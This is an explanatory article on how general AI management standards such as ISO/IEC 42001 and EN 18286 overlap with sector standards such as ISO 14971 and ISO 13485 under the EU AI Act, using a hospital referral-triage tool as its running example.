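# When General AI Management Standards and Sector Safety Standards Apply to the Same System

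## What are horizontal and sector standards, and why do both apply to one product?

A company that uses artificial intelligence in a medical device, a car or a lending decision usually has to deal with two families of standards. Horizontal standards cover AI in any industry. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI, and Europe has since added EN 18286, a quality standard for companies under the EU's AI Act. Sector standards cover one industry and its hazards, whether or not the product contains AI. For example, ISO 14971 covers risk in medical devices, and ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Some authorities find no significant contradiction between the two families, while parts of industry report costly duplication. Both could be right, because standards can duplicate work without contradicting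 each other.

### What a standard is and who writes it

The current text of the European Union's standardisation law (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification, "with which compliance is not compulsory", that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous application. European standards bodies work by consensus, a founding principle in the law's original version, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Union, 2012). A published standard is therefore roughly what its drafters could agree on, and agreement can be slow.

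Most of the relevant international standards come from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which work through national members. Their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, JTC 1. Each country has one vote on the standards, as SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, explains. Under the remit published by ISO, SC 42 runs the AI standards programme and gives guidance to other committees that develop AI applications.

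Those other committees keep their own standards. ISO/TC 210 handles quality management for medical devices, IEC/TC 62 handles medical equipment and software, and ISO/TC 22/SC 32 handles electrical and electronic components for road vehicles. Their formal tie to SC 42 is a liaison, which gives one committee access to another's documents. This is fairly limited coordination, given that the same engineer will have to work with both sets of standards. SC 42 and the two medical committees can read each other's documents. The road-vehicle committee can read SC 42's documents, but ISO does not list it among the committees whose documents SC 42 can read.

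In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write standards for the AI Act. Its members are experts from industry, academia and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft the standards. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO standard unchanged if it fits the law, but has to write a new one if it doesn't. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about this work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

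### How a voluntary text gains force

Standards have their strongest effect through law. EU product laws state essential requirements in general terms and leave much of the engineering detail to standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, which must meet its full technical and organisational requirements. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

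A European standard developed from such a request is a harmonised standard. The citation gives it presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the product then has to disprove conformity. A maker may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show for itself that the product meets every one of those requirements.

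EN 18286 went through these steps in 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their announcement, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the citation followed in October. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as published and the rest as still under development, after two missed deadlines. Medical devices have a much fuller list under the same mechanism, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) revised it in June for subjects as narrow as transfusion equipment and washer-disinfectors.

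The EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott case that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the environmental group ECOS recounts in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018). In March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, a ruling that the European Commission (2024) cites in a decision on medical-device standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports Commission proposals that could also change how standards are drafted, making the system faster and giving smaller companies more representation.

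A standard can also gain force without being cited. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Europe recognise ISO 14971, according to *How standards support artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2021) from BSI, the British standards body. Customers can require a standard by contract, and ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. A small supplier has little choice about following a voluntary standard if its main customer insists on a certificate.

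### Organisations and products

A management system standard governs how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, assesses risk and improves, but it does not set performance levels for the organisation's products. ISO/IEC 42001 is one such standard, and the policies, roles, processes and controls it requires make up an AI management system. A product safety standard sets out what the maker of a particular product must show before the residual risk (the risk that remains after protective measures) counts as acceptable.

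Some sector standards govern management rather than products. ISO 13485, a medical standard, covers the maker's quality management system (QMS), the documented processes by which a maker ensures that its products meet requirements. ISO's catalogue of management system standards, *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, classes both ISO 13485 and the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 as standards against which an organisation can claim conformance. Of the two, only ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO's Harmonized Structure, a common layout that helps a company run one management system for several standards. A device maker that wants a single system for both therefore has to reconcile their different layouts.

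The AI Act leads horizontal standards to focus more on the product. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper by the JRC, the Commission's science service, argues for this shift. It says existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas standards for the Act have to address risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

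The two kinds of standard involve different checks. Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not certify companies; outside certification bodies do the audits. When one of them certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001, it confirms that the company's management system meets the standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment* treats certification as one form of conformity assessment. EU product law uses the wider term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, either the maker carries out the procedure alone or a notified body does. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised for this purpose.

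A device maker could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its software misses too many urgent cases. The certificate's auditors check whether someone is responsible for measuring errors and whether the company acts on the results, but they don't decide what error rate is tolerable in a clinic or clear the device for sale.

### One triage tool, three firms

Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and proposes how soon a specialist should see each patient. The device maker that sells the tool built it on another company's large language model. That model is general-purpose, which means it can do many tasks and other companies build it into their own products.

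Under the AI Act, the hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional activity. The device maker is the provider because it places the system on the market under its own name. Under medical-device law, it is the manufacturer. The AI Act's definition of provider, reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also covers a firm that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own brand. The model company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and has different duties. The type of institution does not determine these roles, so the hospital would be the provider if it had built the tool and put it into service under its own name.

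Which rules apply depends largely on the product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it. The Act's definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, also includes the specific context of use. The device maker's software falls under medical-device law because the maker states that it ranks referrals by medical urgency. The same language model in a program for booking meeting rooms would not be a medical device, even inside the same hospital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, treats AI components similarly. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.

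General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly because its makers state no particular use. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes the argument that most responsibility should therefore move to the deployer. It also says regulators would likely reply that a provider has acknowledged a high-risk application as a function of its system if its acceptable-use policy includes that application.

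These are the main texts that reach each firm:

| Firm | Role | Horizontal texts | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Act rules for general-purpose models; the EU Code of Practice, if it signs; ISO/IEC 42001 by choice | None directly, though the device maker can impose terms by contract |
| Device maker | Provider of the AI system and manufacturer of the device | AI Act rules for high-risk systems, from August 2028; EN 18286 as one way to meet the quality-system part; ISO/IEC 42001 by choice | The EU medical devices regulation; ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 (software life cycle) as ways to meet it |
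| Hospital | Deployer | AI Act duties of deployers; ISO/IEC 42001 by choice | The device maker's instructions for use; the manufacturers' standards do not address it as a user |

The medical device maker has the longest list of requirements, as legislators intended. *Annex I* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists product laws in two sections. The medical devices regulation is in Section A, whose laws apply together with the Act. Laws on cars are in Section B, where the Act works mainly through the sector's own law.

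The model company has no harmonised standard to follow. According to the Parliament's briefing, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and pointed instead to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. Part of the Code concerns systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. For that risk, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four are responsibilities within the model company, and none concerns how well a particular hospital tool sorts referrals.

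The JRC expected the standards for high-risk systems to cover systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the device maker has to show that the whole tool meets the requirements, including the model it did not build.

### Why AI got its own standards and the sectors kept theirs

The standards bodies saw AI as a technology that many industries would share. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshops* calls it an "enabling horizontal technology" and describes how SC 42 collects use cases from industry-specific committees and identifies the technical requirements they have in common. Biased training data, for example, is a problem in both hospitals and banks, so it would be wasteful for each industry to define it from scratch.

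Coverage was another reason. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses, and neither has a tradition of product safety standards comparable to that of medical devices. Even where such a tradition exists, the JRC counted fundamental rights among the new elements that AI risk management would have to add. A device maker that already checks whether its product could injure patients now also has to check whether it treats some of them unfairly.

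The sectors had good reasons to keep their own standards. BSI argued in 2021 that medical regulations and standards developed alongside the technologies they govern and rest on long shared experience of how well those technologies work. It thought the core steps of ISO 14971 (analysing, evaluating and controlling risk, then judging what remains) would stay the same for AI but would need additional guidance on new kinds of failure. Replacing ISO 14971 with a general AI standard would have discarded a process that regulators already accept.

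A horizontal standard can also only be so specific. The JRC conceded that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and said much the same about logging and human oversight. A horizontal standard can require the device maker to choose a suitable measure of accuracy and justify the choice. But whether missing one urgent referral in 200 is acceptable depends on the disease, what happens to the patient in the meantime, and how often human staff miss one. Those are medical questions, and the medical standards provide a process for answering them.

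Banking and insurance need a looser sense of "sector standard", because the texts that most affect a lender's AI are supervisory rules from the public authorities that oversee banks. ISO does have a financial services committee, ISO/TC 68, with its own liaison to SC 42. The supervisory rules call for model risk management, in which banks validate, monitor and govern the models they use in decisions. The harm from these models is mainly financial. A bad credit model loses the bank money when it approves people who cannot repay, and harms applicants who could repay when it rejects them. It can also reject some groups unfairly, which is a fundamental-rights harm under the AI Act that rules meant to keep banks solvent may not address.

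## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and why did Europe write a separate quality standard?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a process for managing its AI, but leaves most of the decisions in that process to the organisation. The AI Act takes several of those decisions away from companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe, which is the main reason the European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 instead of relying on the international standard.

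### ISO/IEC 42001 from clause 4 to clause 10

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an organisation must meet all of them to claim conformity, whether it develops, sells or only uses AI.

Suppose the maker of the hospital triage tool adopts the standard. Under clause 4, it identifies the laws, customers and other circumstances that affect its work with AI, and states its own role, such as developer or user. It then decides the scope of its AI management system, which could be the whole company or just the team that builds the triage tool. The company could even leave the tool out and cover only the chatbot that its own staff use. An auditor can object to a scope that ignores the circumstances the company identified, but the standard doesn't list systems that the scope must include.

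Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, including the assessment of risks and impacts. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure how well the management system works, audit itself and have management review the results, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures and keep improving.

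Much of this would look familiar to anyone who has run an information-security system, because ISO's information-security standard uses the same layout. Most of the AI-specific material is in clause 6 and the annexes.

### How a company assesses risk and chooses controls

The company first sets its AI risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. It then identifies risks to its AI objectives. Risk here means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas product safety standards define it in terms of harm. For each risk, the company estimates the likelihood and the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

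The method has to give consistent and comparable results, but the standard sets no threshold. One maker might accept a triage tool that misses one urgent referral in 200, while a competitor might accept no more than one in 2,000. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if they applied their criteria consistently.

The standard also requires the company to assess how the AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. The maker of the triage tool might ask whether the software ranks patients lower when their family doctors write very short letters. It must document the answer and consider it in the risk assessment. This partly addresses the JRC's complaint that international AI standards protect the organisation's objectives, since the company must consider patients. But the complaint still has some merit, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of harm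 at which the company must hold the product back.

The company treats its risks with controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs or recording where data came from. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. The company decides which controls it needs, then checks its list against Annex A for anything it missed. It can also add its own controls.

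The organization records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each control in Annex A. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

Excluding a control can be reasonable. A hospital that buys finished AI tools has little use for a control on preparing training data, but a device maker that fine-tunes a language model on old referral letters would struggle to justify excluding it. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore operate different controls, and a customer needs to see the statement of applicability to know which ones.

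### What an auditor checks

Certification bodies follow a general standard for auditing management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and for the time spent on audits.

The first certification audit has two stages. First, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

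For example, if the device maker's procedure requires a test before every release, the auditor can ask for the latest test record. The auditor can also ask how the maker chose its limit for missed urgent referrals, and can record a nonconformity if nobody knows. But if the maker has a documented reason for a lenient limit, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no stricter figure for the auditor to apply.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

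Several large AI companies obtained certificates early. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies; the workplace assistant Q Business; the document reader Textract; and the speech-to-text service Transcribe. The AI developer Anthropic announced its certificate, from the audit firm Schellman, in January 2025. Microsoft followed in 2025 with one for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Amazon and Anthropic received their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so their auditors had no published international standard specifically for auditing AI management systems.

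A certificate's scope matters more than the company name on it. A certificate for four Amazon services does not cover Amazon's other services that use AI. The Bedrock certificate concerns how Amazon manages Bedrock, so a buyer can learn little from it about how another company trained a model that Amazon offers there.

A certificate still helps the device maker choose a language model. It shows that outside auditors found a working system, with people responsible for risks and a routine for correcting failures. That makes it somewhat more likely that the model company will handle a complaint properly. It provides no figure for how often the model misreads a referral letter, so the device maker will have to measure that itself.

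### What the AI Act asks for instead

Article 17(1) of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. The quality management system must include thirteen elements, among them a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring, incident reporting and an accountability framework.

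Article 17(2) lets a provider scale the system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. Article 17(3) lets a provider that already needs a quality system under sector law build the thirteen elements into that system. Article 17(4) has separate provisions for financial institutions.

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to run such a system, and BSI says this is why the Commission requested a standard. In a webinar on the new standard, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. It found nothing in either on a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, on reporting serious incidents under the Act, or on communicating with authorities and notified bodies. On post-market monitoring, it found only that ISO/IEC 42001 has companies evaluate their own performance as organisations.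 ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on data, but a company can choose to leave them out.

BSI's table slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Annex A has controls on telling users about incidents and on identifying the company's duties to report information to outside parties, which can include regulators. These could lead a careful company to the Act's reporting rules. But it would have to find the rules and deadlines in the Act, and an auditor working only from ISO/IEC 42001 would have no list of them to check. BSI also sells standards and certifies companies, so it has some commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need both standards.

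### Quality as compliance with the law

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, wrote EN 18286 to fill those gaps. It released the full draft for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) and may have changed details before publication. It did change the scope, which in the draft covered organisations that provide AI systems, without singling out high-risk ones. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the final version, describes a standard primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

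The draft differs from older quality standards most importantly in how it defines quality. Under ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. CEN-CENELEC defined it as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, and added that this means compliance with the AI Act. By this definition, the triage tool lacks quality if it keeps no logs, even if doctors love it, and it could have quality despite being slow and irritating.

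The draft also narrows the word "requirement". ISO's usual definition includes needs that are "generally implied", but the draft omits that phrase, so a requirement must be both stated and obligatory. This suits a standard that supports a law, because a provider can work through a finite list. The draft recommends some steps beyond a provider's legal duties, such as identifying and reducing a system's environmental impacts and considering whether to consult the people it could affect, but does not require them. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires a company to find out what interested parties expect.

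The list of obligations starts with the Act's seven groups of essential requirements: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. The provider chooses how to show compliance with each requirement. It can follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal or a common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. It can also use another standard or its own technical solution, but then it must justify the choice and give objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

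For now, the first option offers almost nothing, because EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited. A device maker that adopts this standard today gets a structure for organising its evidence on risk, data and accuracy, but still has to decide for itself what evidence is good enough.

### Requirements for each AI system

Under the draft, a provider keeps one set of quality-system documents for all its AI systems and separate technical documentation for each system. It also has to translate the law into requirements for each system that are complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers individual systems, most clearly in its impact assessment, but many of its system-level measures are controls that a company can exclude.

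The difference is clearest on five points:

| Point | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286 (public draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Annex A control on verification and validation; the company sets the criteria and can justify an exclusion | Clause 8.4: test plans for each system with acceptance limits; validation before sale |
| Suppliers | Annex A control on keeping suppliers in line with the company's own approach to AI | Clause 9.2: selection criteria, monitoring and re-evaluation; supplied parts stay under the provider's quality system |
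| Changes | Clauses 6.3 and 8.1: plan changes to the management system and control changes to operations | Clause 9.3: review planned and unintended changes to each system for new risks |
| After sale | Clause 9.1 and a control on operation and monitoring; the company decides what to measure | Clause 9.4: monitoring of each system until nobody uses it any more |
| Serious incidents | Annex A controls on informing users and identifying reporting duties | Clause 9.5: reports to authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days |

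The draft requires tests to have numerical limits or some other verifiable measure of success. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves testing to a control that a company can exclude. But the provider still chooses the limits, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

The clause on suppliers could be the hardest for the device maker, because the most important part of its tool comes from the model company. The draft requires the provider to control supplied components through its quality system and verify that they meet requirements. It also recommends that the provider tell suppliers what it expects of their quality systems and how they should disclose vulnerabilities. These obligations all fall on the provider, which also remains responsible for any work it outsources. A small device maker can test the model, ask for a fixed version and negotiate for notice of updates, but EN 18286 gives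 it no right to inspect how a much larger company trained the model.

If the model company then replaces the model with a newer one, the device maker has to review the effect on its tool. The change counts as a substantial modification if it wasn't planned for in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The draft lets the device maker describe expected changes in advance, along with the test data, the acceptance limits, the update process and the combined effect of several changes. This would work well for a yearly retraining on new letters. It is less promising for a replacement model whose behaviour the device maker can't predict, since the device maker would have to specify the expected change in performance beforehand.

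Monitoring after sale also depends on the hospital. The device maker may never learn which patients turned out to be urgent. If a provider can't detect problems without the deployer, the draft requires the provider to include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use when they are necessary to reduce risk. The provider also has to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, such as a single event, a cluster of events or a gradual drift in performance.

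The draft's incident clause requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the AI system or considers one reasonably plausible. The provider must report immediately where possible, and at the latest within two days for incidents that involve critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The first report may be incomplete. The provider also needs a procedure through which the hospital can report an incident to it and suspend use of the tool.

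### How much of the older standards carries over

JTC 21 took a fair amount from ISO/IEC 42001. According to notes in the draft, the clauses on top management, quality policy, objectives and the handling of nonconformities are modified from ISO/IEC 42001. The clause on documenting nonconformities is identical. The optional process for staff to report concerns also comes from ISO/IEC 42001.

Two annexes compare the draft's clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Most clauses have a counterpart in both. The strategy for regulatory compliance has none, and the table entry for the clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents, is also blank. The annexes match little more than headings, though, so a company can't tell from them whether its existing procedure for staff competence will pass unchanged.

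The draft does not require a separate quality system. CEN-CENELEC wrote that a provider can use it to complement the system it already has under sector rules, and gave ISO 13485 for medical devices as an example. In principle, a device maker can therefore run one system for both sets of requirements, but it still has to add the AI-specific procedures and keep evidence for each.

### From public draft to legal effect

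The public comment stage, which European standards bodies call the enquiry, began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The committee was already late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted two weeks earlier. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote. If it did, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

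EN 18286 seems to have gone to a formal vote anyway. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists a vote closing on 11 June 2026, which fits the June approval that CEN and CENELEC announced. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The standard went from enquiry to citation in less than a year.

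When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it cited delays to this and the other standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

### Does the presumption cover Article 17?

The citation should create a presumption of conformity. BSI advertises EN 18286 as providing one for the AI Act, while Smith, in a post on the public draft titled *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim more specifically as a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

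The wording of the Act makes this less certain. Under Article 40(1), as adopted in 2024, high-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which cover the AI system itself (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17 is in Section 3, which covers the obligations of providers and others. Read literally, the presumption doesn't extend to Article 17, the article that EN 18286 mainly exists to support. The presumption also applies to AI systems, and a company's quality management system isn't an AI system.

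The public draft contains the same tension. In it, CEN-CENELEC noted that the Act's essential requirements are those in Section 2, but the "Essential Requirements" column in the annex linking the standard to the law is drawn almost entirely from Article 17. The other entries are Article 72, on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. Only the sentence from Article 11(1) belongs to Section 2.

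There are decent arguments for a broader reading. Recital 121 of the Act describes harmonised standards as a way for providers to show conformity with the regulation's requirements, without limiting this to one section. The Commission also requested a standard on quality management and then cited it, which would be odd if the citation had almost no effect. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as a way to meet Article 17, and most companies will never notice the problem.

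Whether the presumption applies could matter in a dispute. If an authority decided that the device maker's monitoring plan was too weak, the presumption would put the burden of proof on the authority. Without it, the device maker would have to prove compliance, with the standard as good evidence in its favour. Courts will have little occasion to settle this before August 2028, when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply to medical devices.

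Even on the broad reading, the presumption has limits. The annex lists Article 17(2), on proportionality, as "Not covered", so a small company that scales down its quality management system to fit its size gets no presumption that it cut the right things. For risk management, the presumption applies only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not specify such a system.

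### The standards that are still missing

A separate draft, prEN 18228, covers Article 9 and is probably the most important of the missing standards. The quality draft takes its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228 and refers to it for controlling risks, reviewing changes and treating new risks after sale. When the quality draft went out for comment in October 2025, prEN 18228 was still a working draft.

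The quality draft lists these related standards:

| Draft | Subject | Part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10, together with prEN 18284 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
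| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Event logging | Supports logging and monitoring |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | Supports accuracy |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Supports accuracy |

The emergency measures of October 2025 were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but none of those in the table had been published by late October. The order in which they will appear is hard to predict. For example, Smith wrote in 2025 that the experts had reached consensus on ISO/IEC 24970, the event logging standard, but that the quality standard had moved ahead of it toward a ballot.

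If JTC 21 skips the formal vote on a draft and leaves the comments for a later edition, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The Commission still has to check each standard before citing it, which should catch conflicts with the Act, but a clumsy test method could easily pass.

JTC 21 could also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, separately from EN 18286. Adoption without a citation would not create a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming easier to use in Europe. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* reports that a German version is now available.

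### Is ISO/IEC 42001 a good place to start?

One argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it applies to more kinds of organization than EN 18286. EN 18286 addresses providers, so it offers little to the hospital, which only deploys the triage tool. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers organizations that use AI, and the hospital could use it to decide who approves new tools and who reviews complaints about them. The model company could use it across its whole business and show the same certificate to customers in Europe, the United States and Japan. BSI presents EN 18286 as an additional layer for the Act, not as a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001.

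A company that runs ISO/IEC 42001 already has part of what it needs for EN 18286. It has a policy, assigned roles, training records, internal audits and a way to correct failures, and JTC 21 modelled several EN 18286 clauses on those parts. The company can add the missing legal duties to its existing system, because under ISO/IEC 42001 it can choose extra controls and is expected to take account of applicable laws.

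A company that relies on ISO/IEC 42001 alone may not meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, because the standard lets it set its own scope, risk criteria and controls. Its certificate may not cover the product a customer wants to buy. The standard also contains none of the Act's deadlines for reporting incidents and gives no presumption of conformity. The company therefore has to work out the remaining requirements of Article 17 from the text of the Act and then persuade an authority that it has met them.

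Article 17(3) lets the device maker extend its existing ISO 13485 system, so starting with a new ISO/IEC 42001 system would make little sense unless customers ask for the certificate. A software company that wants to sell a hiring tool and has never run a quality system has more to gain from starting with ISO/IEC 42001. It would still benefit from reading EN 18286 first, so that its test records and supplier contracts are in a form it can reuse.

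## Where do the two kinds of standard disagree?

Horizontal and sector standards duplicate each other in many places, and they often use the same word for different things. Cases where following one means breaking the other are much harder to find. The most important difference for safety is the meaning of "risk". A company can rate a fault as tolerable in its AI risk register and unacceptable in its product file, and still follow both standards. The clearest examples come from medical devices, because ISO 14971 and the AI standards set out similar steps.

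### Four kinds of difference

A company that follows two standards can run into four kinds of difference:

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The same work needs two records | Internal audits at planned intervals: ISO/IEC 42001 clause 9.2 and ISO 13485 clause 8.2.4 |
| Divergence | The same word leads to different tests | "Risk": the effect of uncertainty in ISO/IEC 42001 clause 3.7, the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971 |
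| Contradiction | Meeting one requirement breaks another | No documented case; the closest candidate is continual improvement (ISO/IEC 42001 clause 10.1) against control of design changes (ISO 13485 clause 7.3.9) |
| Silence | Neither standard settles the matter | The highest tolerable rate of missed urgent findings: ISO/IEC 42001 clause 6.1.1 and ISO 14971 clause 1 leave it to the company |

Duplication wastes effort but does little other harm. An internal auditor who checks whether staff tested the latest release has gathered evidence for both audit clauses, but a company with two separate management systems would still plan two audits and write two reports. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, says some ISO/IEC 42001 requirements repeat those of other management standards, and it advises companies to extend the management system they already have. It guessed,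 without concrete experience, that a typical ISO/IEC 42001 project takes nine to eighteen months and can use a person-year or more of internal work. Much of that work would be new, so duplication should account for only part of it.

No contradictions have been documented, though the evidence is thin. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), two regulatory and quality specialists, compared the AI Act with the EU's medical devices regulation in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* and called them "complementary rather than contradictory". The Johner Institute criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 for redundancy, vague requirements and mismatched terms, but doesn't name any two requirements that a maker can't meet together. The EU's banking authority found no significant contradictions in its sector. None of them checked the standards clause by clause, so a contradiction could still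 turn up.

The two kinds of standard probably contradict each other in few places. They would do so only if one required what the other forbade, and these standards mostly require companies to have processes and rarely forbid anything. They also leave out most of the numbers. If neither standard sets a limit for missed findings, for example, their limits can't conflict. The conflict appears later, when the company sets the limits itself, possibly in two different departments.

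### What counts as a risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, shortens this to the "effect of uncertainty" and adds that the effect can be positive or negative. Under clause 6.1.2, a company identifies the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, so the maker of a triage tool could list unexpectedly strong sales as a risk.

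ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write safety into standards, uses the same definition. Under this definition, good outcomes are not risks. They matter only as benefits, which the maker can weigh against the risk that remains. ISO 14971 limits benefits to individual health, patient management and public health, so the maker's revenue from strong sales is neither a risk nor a benefit.

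The definitions also differ on what reduces a risk. If the maker buys insurance against claims from injured patients, its profits become less uncertain, so one risk to its objectives falls. But the tool injures just as many patients as before, so the risk under ISO 14971 doesn't change.

European AI standards now contain both meanings of risk. The Slovenian standards body, SIST, lists a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2026), while the drafts of EN 18286, on quality, and EN 18228, on AI risk management, define risk in terms of harm. ISO confirmed ISO 14971 without revision in March 2025, so its definition isn't about to change. A European device maker will probably have to work with both meanings for years.

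### Whose harm counts

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the widest range of harms because it includes harm to the company itself as well as to individuals and society. ISO 14971 covers injury to patients, users and other people, and damage to property or the environment, but expressly excludes business risk.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public draft of EN 18228, is closer to ISO 14971. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people in one of those ways. If a device overheats and ruins furniture in an empty room, that counts as harm under ISO 14971, but the AI draft may not cover it.

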